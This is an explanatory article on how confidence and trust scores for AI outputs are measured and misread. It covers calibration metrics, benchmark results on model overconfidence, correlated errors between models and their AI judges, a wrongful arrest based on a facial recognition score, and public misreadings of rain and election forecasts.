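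The scale itself encourages her to read the score as a probability, because probabilities also run from 0 to 1 and people commonly write them as percentages. The instructions to the verifying model add to the confusion by asking how "certain" or "confident" it is. A scale from 0 to 1,000, or plain ranks such as "12th of 400", would give the same ordering and look much less like a chance of being right.

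### Agreement with a source

A score can also have a clear target event other than truth. CONSTRUCT, like a groundedness rating, checks an output only against the supplied document.

The shopkeeper's call shows the difference. He gives the date as Thursday 22 August 2025, but that day was a Friday, so either the date or the weekday is wrong. The benchmark's answer key accepts 22 August as the date of the accident. The verifying model marks the date as matching the text, and the group of fields containing it scores 0.95. That is a reasonable score for copying what the caller said. An insurer deciding whether a policy covered the day of the accident would need to find out from another source when the customer actually fell.

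Extra sources don't always make a figure more reliable. If the manager's report took its market size from a trade association that exaggerates it, adding more articles that repeat the association's figure might raise a groundedness rating but would provide no independent evidence.

### The claims a decision depends on

Suppose the manager's decision depends on only three of the 20 claims: the growth rate, the date the subsidy ends and the price of the main competitor's bike. If each has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 86%. That is more relevant to her than the 36% for the whole report, because a mistake in a competitor's founding year wouldn't change her decision.

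The 86% figure is based on the assumption that the three claims are as reliable as the rest. An average of 95% could also come from 17 easy claims that are each 99% certain and three hard ones that are each about 72% certain. If she needs the three hard ones, the chance that all of them are right falls to about 38%. The average would still be 95% if the hard claims were ones she didn't need.

### A "93% match"

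Police use of facial recognition shows what can happen when people act on a number without knowing its target event. The software converts a photograph of an unknown person into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of stored photographs, and lists the closest faces. Each comparison gets a similarity score, which some systems display as a percentage. An affidavit published by the US defence lawyers' association NACDL (2019) gives "Match 96.03%" as an example.

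In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran images of the suspect through facial recognition software. The investigating officer recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. This account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the ACLU filed for Dillon in his lawsuit against the city, the officers and the sheriff.

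According to Dillon, the officer called him and said he was "convinced" that Dillon was the man in the video. The arrest warrant application repeated the 93% figure. A judge signed the warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon at his home in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped all charges that October.

The phrase "93% match" may have accurately reported what the software displayed. But as the complaint explains, the score measures how close two templates are, not the probability that two photographs show the same person. That probability also depends on the base rate, which is tiny in a search like this because nearly everyone in the database is innocent.

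The complaint doesn't establish which database the sergeant searched. One that his office could use, called FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and its size is enough to show the arithmetic. Assume that each image shows a different person, that the culprit is among them, and that the software is sure to give him at least 93. Assume also that it gives such a high score to only one in a million other people, an invented rate that would be impressive for a blurred photograph. The search would then produce about 38.5 false matches on average, alongside the one true match. The probability that any particular person with a score of 93 or more is the culprit would be

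1 / (1 + 38.5) ≈ 2.5%

For the probability to be 93%, the software would have to give a score that high to only about one innocent person in 500 million. If the culprit isn't in the database, the probability is zero, however high the best score is.

The length of the list matters too. New York's police system returned 200 or more candidates per search, according to NACDL. At most one person on such a list can be the culprit, so a candidate picked at random has at most a 0.5% chance of being him. The top candidate should have a better chance, but an officer can't work out how much better from the similarity score alone. The ACLU alleges that the sergeant never told the investigating officer how many candidates the search had returned or what the others had scored.

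The officer had a second piece of evidence. The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100%" sure. But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the suspect, and the complaint argues that the police chose the other five faces for their resemblance to Dillon. A witness who remembered the suspect would be likely to pick Dillon whether or not he was guilty. Both identifications depended on his resemblance to the suspect, so multiplying their chances of error as if they were independent would badly overstate the evidence. The warrant application left out that a search of licence-plate cameras had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident.

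The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs FACES, agrees that such a result doesn't identify anyone. In Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office says that results are "never 'matches'" and calls the arrest "a people problem". Jacksonville Beach's written policy already described FACES results as "strictly investigative leads" before the search, but it didn't explain what further evidence an officer needed or how to interpret a score.

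According to the complaint, Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests based only on a facial recognition result followed by a photo lineup, and at least 20 jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition. The complaint alleges that the Jacksonville Beach police neither retrained officers nor added the missing safeguards to their policy after prosecutors dropped the case.

More wrongful arrests in the area have since become public. The Jacksonville sheriff's office also relied on a false match in the case of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man accused of car theft. He spent more than 50 days in jail, according to *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (Action News Jax, 2026), and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported on another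 innocent man whom the same office had wrongly identified as a suspect.

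## Do the scores track whether the output is right?

Most trust scores carry some information about whether an output is right, but less than their decimal places suggest. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, the better methods ranked right outputs above wrong ones more often than chance. But the scores were often far from the actual share of outputs that were right, and a method that did well on one kind of task could do badly on another.

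To test a score, a company needs a batch of outputs, the score of each one, and a verdict on whether each is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already supply what is needed. Yet they found no calibration results in the public reports on any of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

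### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a company checks 100 outputs and finds that 80 are right. Product A gave every output a score of 0.80. Product B gave 0.60 to each of the 80 right outputs and 0.50 to each of the 20 wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the outputs into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share of outputs that are right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

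ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − a_b|

Here N is the number of outputs, n_b is the number in band b, s_b is their average score and a_b is the share of them that are right. Product A has one band, with a score of 0.80, and 80% of its outputs are right, so its ECE is 0. For Product B, the gap between the score and the share right is 0.40 on 80 outputs and 0.50 on the other 20, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.42.

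The result depends on where the tester draws the bands. A single band from 0.5 to 0.7 would hold all of B's outputs. Their average score is 0.58 and 80% of them are right, so B's ECE would drop to 0.22.

The Brier score avoids bands. It is the average squared difference between each score s_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (s_i − y_i)²

A perfect score gets 0. If all the outputs in each band have the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

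Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (n_b / N)(s_b − a_b)². It measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name.
- Resolution is Σ (n_b / N)(a_b − a)², where a is the share of all outputs that are right. It measures how well the bands separate right outputs from wrong ones.
- Uncertainty is a(1 − a). It depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for every score that anyone might give them.

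Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 means a score separates right outputs from wrong ones no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

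| Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.42 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.178 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.178 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Product A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every output the same score, so it can't help anyone choose which outputs to check. Product B's scores separate all 20 wrong outputs from the right ones, yet its Brier score is slightly worse. A company that knew B's record could correct its scores by reading 0.60 as "right" and 0.50 as "wrong". A's identical scores can't be corrected this way.

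### Stated confidence in recent models

For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367.

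A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But the uncertainty term differs because the volunteer and the models got different shares of their answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions, so stating a confidence of 0.827 every time would have given it a score of 0.143. The volunteer was right on 70.5%, so stating 0.705 every time would have given a score of 0.208. Varying the confidence between questions cut the volunteer's score in half and Gemini's by 28%. The volunteer knew more about which answers were doubtful than the near-identical scores suggest.

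Work with documents is closer to what the manager needs. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on a folder of invented financial documents, with 41 questions that required combining facts from several of them. Each model answered every question three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, and 82.9% of its answers were right.

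Anthropic's Fable 5 did better at the top of the scale. It gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 94.5, and 94.8% of those were right. It gave another 20 answers a confidence between 80 and 89, averaging 86, but only 65% of those were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, Fable 5's accuracy on answers rated 90 or more fell to 88.9%, but its average confidence in them fell only to 93.5.

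These gaps are probably too large, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". With the irrelevant documents present, 72% of all the models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

Calibration errors are much larger on very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, then state a probability for each before trying. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but the model solved nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every problem a 50% probability.

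The ranking was still useful. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.714, but that figure rests on only nine successes, five of which came from two groups of linked problems. The design also exaggerates the miscalibration somewhat, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest will tend to pick ones it has overrated.

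A model can also be good at a task and bad at judging its own answers. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had models rate texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness and formality, and counted a rating as right if it was close enough to a human one. Of the eight models tested, GPT-5-mini ranked the texts most like humans did, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.466.

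Wang and colleagues also showed that keeping only a model's confident answers, a step meant to remove bad data, can move an estimate further from the one based on human labels. They used GPT-5-nano to rate sentences from 37 sets of US Federal Reserve minutes by how strongly each favoured tighter monetary policy, and then estimated how policy stance moved with consumer prices. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with the model's ratings. It fell to 0.0261 when they kept only ratings with a stated confidence above 90.

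### Scores built from several answers or checks

Comparing a model's repeated answers usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than asking the model how sure it is. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tests a variant in which a program puts an irrelevant sentence on the same general topic before the question and measures how much the answers change. The table shows AUROCs averaged over 16 models.

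| Task | Changed context | Repeated question | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| Facts in long texts (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| Statistics exam (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

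Stated confidence was close to a coin toss on every task. Changing the context beat plain repetition each time, by about 0.02 to 0.08. The task mattered far more than the choice between those two methods, since the same method scored 0.917 on school maths and 0.597 on statistics. A vendor who quotes a single AUROC therefore tells the manager little about how well the score works on market reports. Changing the context also takes a lot of computation, as Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers per question both with and without the added sentences.

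Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT, the Cleanlab method that sends five requests to a verifying model, on four datasets and the outputs of five models. It had the highest AUROC for whole documents in every test. Ordinary AI judges did moderately well, and the performance of token probabilities varied widely from model to model. CONSTRUCT also beat the judges at finding wrong fields, even when a judge used a separate request for every field. The verifier was GPT-4.1-mini, so a small, cheap model could detect errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

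Removing any one of the five requests lowered the average AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7%, while adding more raised it by less than 1%. However, the comparison with AI judges gave CONSTRUCT an advantage, because the judges also scored qualities such as creativity, while CONSTRUCT's requests concentrate on whether the output is correct. A judge prompted to focus more strictly on correctness might have narrowed the gap.

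Some researchers instead train a detector on examples already marked right or wrong. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, combined 15 indicators drawn mostly from token probabilities and a small model's internal activity. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the right answers the detector recognises as right and the wrong answers it recognises as wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. On medical questions, their simpler detector scored between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on which small model wrote the answers. On short computer programs, it scored 0.78.

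### How the test affects the result

Published figures for the same method can differ because testers set it up differently. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets and changed only the text that came before each answer when they read off its token probabilities. They kept the answer, its stated confidence and its verdict fixed.

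The token-based score averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question. After the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability, it averaged 0.732 and had an AUROC of 0.757. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than the token-based score's after the bare question but lower after the original prompt. Most of the change in the token-based score appeared once the prompt asked for a short answer, even without any mention of confidence.

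The ECE of the token-based score also changed a great deal, by 0.287 on average across the 20 pairings of model and question set. It rose in some pairings and fell in others, so its average was almost the same in both set-ups (0.309 and 0.308). The original prompt raised the scores, which improved calibration in eight of the ten pairings where the model got most answers right and in none of the pairings where it got most wrong.

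The verdicts can be unreliable too. Ermilova and colleagues had two language models judge the same 6,845 solutions to maths problems. One model compared each solution with a reference solution and accepted 94%. The other worked without references and accepted 50%. At least 3,000 solutions therefore got opposite verdicts, and a detector trained to match one model would score poorly against the other.

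Human answer keys also contain errors. Goh and Mueller wrote or corrected their own test data because every public dataset they reviewed for this kind of extraction had many mistakes. One listed an examination date as a date of birth, and another gave a lease's end date as "five years". If a model extracts the correct date and gets a high trust score, a test that uses the faulty key counts the high score as a failure.

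### Long reports

A market report is harder to test than a multiple-choice answer. As *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) explains, the usual ways of calibrating a score need a definitive reference answer, and long open-ended reports don't have one. For example, two good reports on the Polish bike market might have few sentences in common.

Researchers can test scores on parts of an output instead of the whole. *SpanUQ* (2026) scores short stretches of generated text and compares the scores with human judgments. People judged 18.6% of the stretches to be wrong. After the researchers discarded the 20% scored as most uncertain, 10.5% of the rest were judged wrong.

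That is a real improvement, although about half of the discarded stretches were correct. Of every 100 stretches, about 18.6 were wrong to begin with. The 80 that were kept contained about 8.4 errors, so the 20 that were discarded must have contained about ten, a little over half of all the errors.

Scoring smaller pieces does not always make calibration easier. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), extra training cut the calibration error of sentence scores by about 40%, but the scores for whole reports remained better calibrated. The manager needs to know whether every claim in a report is correct, and the nearest evidence on that is Goh and Mueller's test of whole documents. Their documents were mostly a sentence or a few paragraphs long, with the answers in the text. A 20-claim report that draws on many outside sources is a much harder case.

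### Judges with the same blind spots

If the model that wrote the report and the model that checks it both learned the wrong subsidy date from the same trade article, the check will pass. Shared errors like this are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time.

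More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. Because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one, this overlap led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

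Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the damage. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. That rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family in one of their tests. Using a checker from a different family lowered the average correlation to 0.26, which would still let 8.2% through.

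The measured results were no more encouraging. Pairs of models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, the rates were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. A more accurate checker would help more than one from a different maker.

A second model can still be worth consulting. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) added disagreement between models to the usual comparison of one model's repeated answers, which raised the AUROC for nearly every combination of model and dataset. Disagreement is good evidence of a problem, but agreement is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

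A judge may also miss an error because it lacks the evidence. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged a faulty answer only after the researchers also showed it three source passages. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models have particular trouble with their own work, correcting errors in their own output 64.5% less often, on average, than errors that come from outside.

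### New data and misleading averages

A detector may rely on features that are specific to its test data. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find false claims that two models both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

Ermilova and colleagues trained their detector on one batch of maths problems and tested it on the next. Using all 15 indicators, it scored 0.52 against one model's verdicts and 0.50 against the other's, which is no better than guessing. They attribute this to a change in the share of correct answers. The stricter model marked 29% of the solutions in the training batch as correct, compared with 72% in the test batch. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detector scored only 0.61 and 0.57 on the training batch. One indicator used alone scored 0.76 on the test batch against the more lenient model's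 verdicts, so combining all 15 made the result worse.

A product's scores can also be accurate on average but wrong for the cases a particular user cares about. In the archive at the manager's company, 57 of 60 reports on Germany were entirely correct, but only 13 of the 40 on smaller markets were. Giving every report a score of 0.70 would produce an ECE of 0 on the whole archive, even though the score would be 25 percentage points too low for Germany and 37.5 points too high for smaller markets such as Poland.

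*ConfidenceBench* also found errors in opposite directions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of well-known books, and slightly underconfident about questions whose answers it could not have known. Averaging across these question types would understate both problems.

The top of the scale needs a separate check because that is where people stop checking outputs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. Although GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same overall ECE (0.12, 0.12 and 0.13), their calibration errors at the highest confidence level were 0.008, 0.12 and 0.05. A company that accepted only top-rated answers could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's ratings much more safely than on Gemini's.

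### Why better models make flags harder to use

Many products turn a low score into a flag that asks a person to check the output. Suppose a flag catches 80% of wrong outputs and also goes up, as a false alarm, on 10% of right ones. The share of flagged outputs that are really wrong is

wc / (wc + (1 − w)f)

where w is the share of all outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the flag catches, and f is the share of right outputs that it flags by mistake. The table applies this to 1,000 outputs from a weaker and a stronger model.

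| | A fifth of outputs wrong | One in fifty wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Right outputs flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Wrong outputs without a flag | 40 | 4 |

With the weaker model, two in three flags identify a real error. With the stronger one, six in seven are false alarms, even though the flag still catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right outputs, and its AUROC could be identical. To keep two in three flags correct for the stronger model and still catch 80% of errors, the product could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of right outputs.

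The company is still better off with the stronger model. Its staff check 114 outputs instead of 240, and four errors get past them instead of 40. But they have to check about seven outputs to find each error, instead of one and a half.

How often a flag is right also depends on whether it marks single fields or whole documents. When GPT-5 extracted personal data in Goh and Mueller's tests, 2.1% of fields were wrong, but 54% of documents contained at least one error. A flag with the same 80% and 10% rates would be right about 15% of the time if it marked fields and about 90% of the time if it marked documents. However, a document flag leaves the reviewer to search 56 fields for the error.

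The example also assumes that the flag still catches 80% of errors when the model improves. That may be optimistic, because more accurate models share more of their errors with the models that check them. To measure the catch rate when one output in fifty is wrong, a company has to check 1,000 outputs to find about 20 errors. Even then, if the flag had caught 16 of those 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

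## What do readers take the number to mean?

Readers interpret the same confidence score in different ways, so even a score that passes every calibration test can mislead them. Weather, climate and election forecasters had this problem before chatbots existed. Researchers have studied how people misread forecasts and tested some ways of wording them more clearly.

### Four readings of one figure

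For their interviews with AI users, Warren and colleagues showed eight people aged 16 to 29 some mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. One answer had a high confidence rating and the next a low one. In one version these ratings were 85% and 30%. All eight people thought it important to know how confident a chatbot was, but between them they took "confidence" to mean four different things:

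- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is right
- how closely the answer follows its source
- proof that the system has already checked the answer

The manager's 95 could measure any of the first three, but the fourth treats the score as proof that the output has been checked. One interviewee said high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to. If the manager reads 85% as the chance that a report is free of error, she should expect about 15 in every 100 such reports to contain an error, but she may expect none if she thinks it means the system has checked everything.

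Several people changed what they took the number to mean during a single interview. A survey that asked them to pick one definition would have made their views look more settled than they were.

Most interviewees preferred a percentage to a label such as "high" because it seemed more exact. Others objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains what it represents or how the system calculated it. They had a point, since the extra precision helps only readers who know what the number measures.

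A sample of eight young Americans can show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or read the chatbot's sources.

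### How much a score changes opinions

In the main experiment, each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day, multiplied two numbers instead of dividing them, and gave a starting dose five times too high.

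Some participants saw the answer alone or with its sources. The rest also saw a sign of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or an assured or cautious sentence. Everyone then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77, and those with a low one averaged 3.62. These averages combine all the formats, but Warren and colleagues found no sign that the gap depended on format. A gap of 0.15 is tiny if people take 85% and 30% to be chances of being right. An answer marked 30% would then probably be wrong, yet low-confidence answers averaged well above the middle of the scale.

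People also had trouble spotting errors themselves. On average, they rated right answers 3.78 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. A high-confidence indicator raised an answer's rating by about as much as that difference.

Before participants learned whether the answer was right, trust was highest with labels and lowest with percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. The difference was small and disappeared once participants found out. Trust then depended on whether the chatbot had been right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, it rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

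On average, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks an expectation the indicator created, and that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. But trust may have fallen further partly because it started higher, since high confidence had produced better first impressions. A score that a company deliberately set low would also no longer be calibrated.

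Participants saw only one screenshot and had nothing to decide, which may be why the effects were small. A manager who sees a score every week and has money at stake might give it more attention.

### What readers pick up from the text

Without a score, people have to guess how reliable an answer is from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such guesses with the models' token probabilities. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

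The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The token probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, partly because of how Steyvers and colleagues chose them. To get a wide spread of model confidence, they included many hard questions, and the two models were right only 55% and 50% of the time. People used to more accurate chatbots would naturally guess too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

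Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. In one version of the experiment, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest replies had nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The average AUROC for spotting errors was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies. Readers should be less confident in a longer market report, since each extra claim could be wrong.

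Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their real confidence. Readers' estimates followed these words closely. When the researchers kept only the replies whose wording happened to match the model's token probability, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This second analysis was a simulation based on existing data, so it doesn't show how people would react to a product that always matched its words to its confidence.

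The strong effect of wording in Steyvers's experiment seems to conflict with the tiny one that Warren and colleagues measured. The likely reason is that Steyvers's participants each judged 40 answers and could compare "sure" with "not sure", while Warren's each saw only one answer. If so, the manager would learn more from 20 claim-level scores side by side than from a single 95 at the top of the page.

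### A 30% chance of rain

American media began reporting the chance of rain as a percentage in 1965. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what such a forecast means. To meteorologists, a 30% chance means that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's.

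About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading from three options. In each European city only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular choice was that it would rain 30% of the time. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region. Both readings imply that rain is certain. When people explained the forecast in their own words, some said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

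Most of these people understood percentages well enough to restate 30% as 3 in 10, but they didn't know the reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. The manager has the same difficulty if she can't tell whether 95% refers to claims in her report or to reports like hers.

People who had lived with percentage forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right reading (the correlation was 0.2). Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. The Dutch weather institute's website explained a 30–70% chance of rain as "Possible" and "In some places", which mixes up probability and area. Psychologist Susan Joslyn reports in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that many people make the same mistakes about a 20% chance of rain.

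The answers a survey offers also affect the results. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare their findings with a 1980 study by Murphy and colleagues of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 3% thought the percentage meant how much of the time it would rain, and 3% how much of the area would get rain. Another 56% thought it meant the chance of rain somewhere in the area, but it meant the chance at any one point, such as their own house. Readers of a trust score could similarly confuse a score for a whole report with a score for a single claim.

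Misreading the forecast made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, those who chose the right reading would take an umbrella on an hour's errand if the chance of rain was at least 56%. The threshold was 54% for people who chose the time reading and 51% for those who chose the region reading. A misread trust score could matter much more, because only some meanings of the manager's 95 imply an error in her report.

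### A chance mistaken for a share

Election forecasts come as two percentages that are easy to confuse: a candidate's expected share of the vote and her chance of winning. In a two-candidate race they are related by

P(win) = Φ((v − 0.5) / σ)

where v is the expected vote share, σ is the standard deviation of the forecast's error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a variable with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is below x. If v is 55% and σ is about 4.4 percentage points, the chance of winning is 87%.

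For *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) described an imaginary US Senate race to 4,151 Americans. They told each person the leading or trailing candidate's expected vote share, that candidate's chance of winning, or both, then asked the person to estimate the vote share and the chance of winning. The table shows the average answers for the forecast above.

| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
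|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw an 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, yet put the chance of winning 17 points below the forecast. Across all forecasts, 8.6% of people who saw only a chance of winning gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share. But some of those who gave a lower chance of winning may have understood the forecast and distrusted it. As Westwood and colleagues point out, many forecasters had given Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance in 2016, so scepticism would have been reasonable.

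Confusing a share with a chance is more dangerous for the manager because the share in the manager's report is higher than the chance. In the election, a 55% vote share goes with an 87% chance of winning, whereas 95% accuracy per claim in the report goes with only about a 36% chance of no errors, if errors are independent. A manager who takes the 95% as the chance that the report has no errors will trust it far too much.

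Practice may help. In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a voting game for money over five rounds, seeing both numbers each time and learning the result of each round. Only 197 ever misreported the chance of winning when Westwood and colleagues asked for it afterwards. The question partly tested memory, so this doesn't prove that the others understood the number.

### Words for probabilities

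According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), AI systems mostly express uncertainty through words such as "likely" and "almost certain". Such words avoid the false precision of a percentage, but people disagree about what they mean, even when an official definition is available.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. People read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. In every sample, they took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely"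 to mean around 70%.

The meaning of a word also depends on the field. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of earlier studies, found that interpretations of "very likely" averaged 84% but varied widely within and between studies. US intelligence agencies define the phrase as 80–95%. A chatbot that was 85% sure of an answer could therefore call it "very likely" under the intelligence definition but not under the IPCC's.

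In some studies, people instead interpreted such words as closer to the extremes. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes work by Teigen and colleagues, whose participants most often linked "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never occurred. For example, they used "improbable" for an exam grade that no student had received. The results probably differ because the IPCC survey asked people to put a number on a word, whereas Teigen's participants had to find an outcome that the word suited. With a label such as "low confidence", the manager can't know whether other readers have 5% or 40% in mind.

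### Likelihood and confidence

"Confidence" can mean either how likely something is or how good the evidence is for an estimate. Someone who has examined a fair coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who has heard one rumour about a subsidy might also put the chance of its renewal at 50%, but have very little confidence in that figure.

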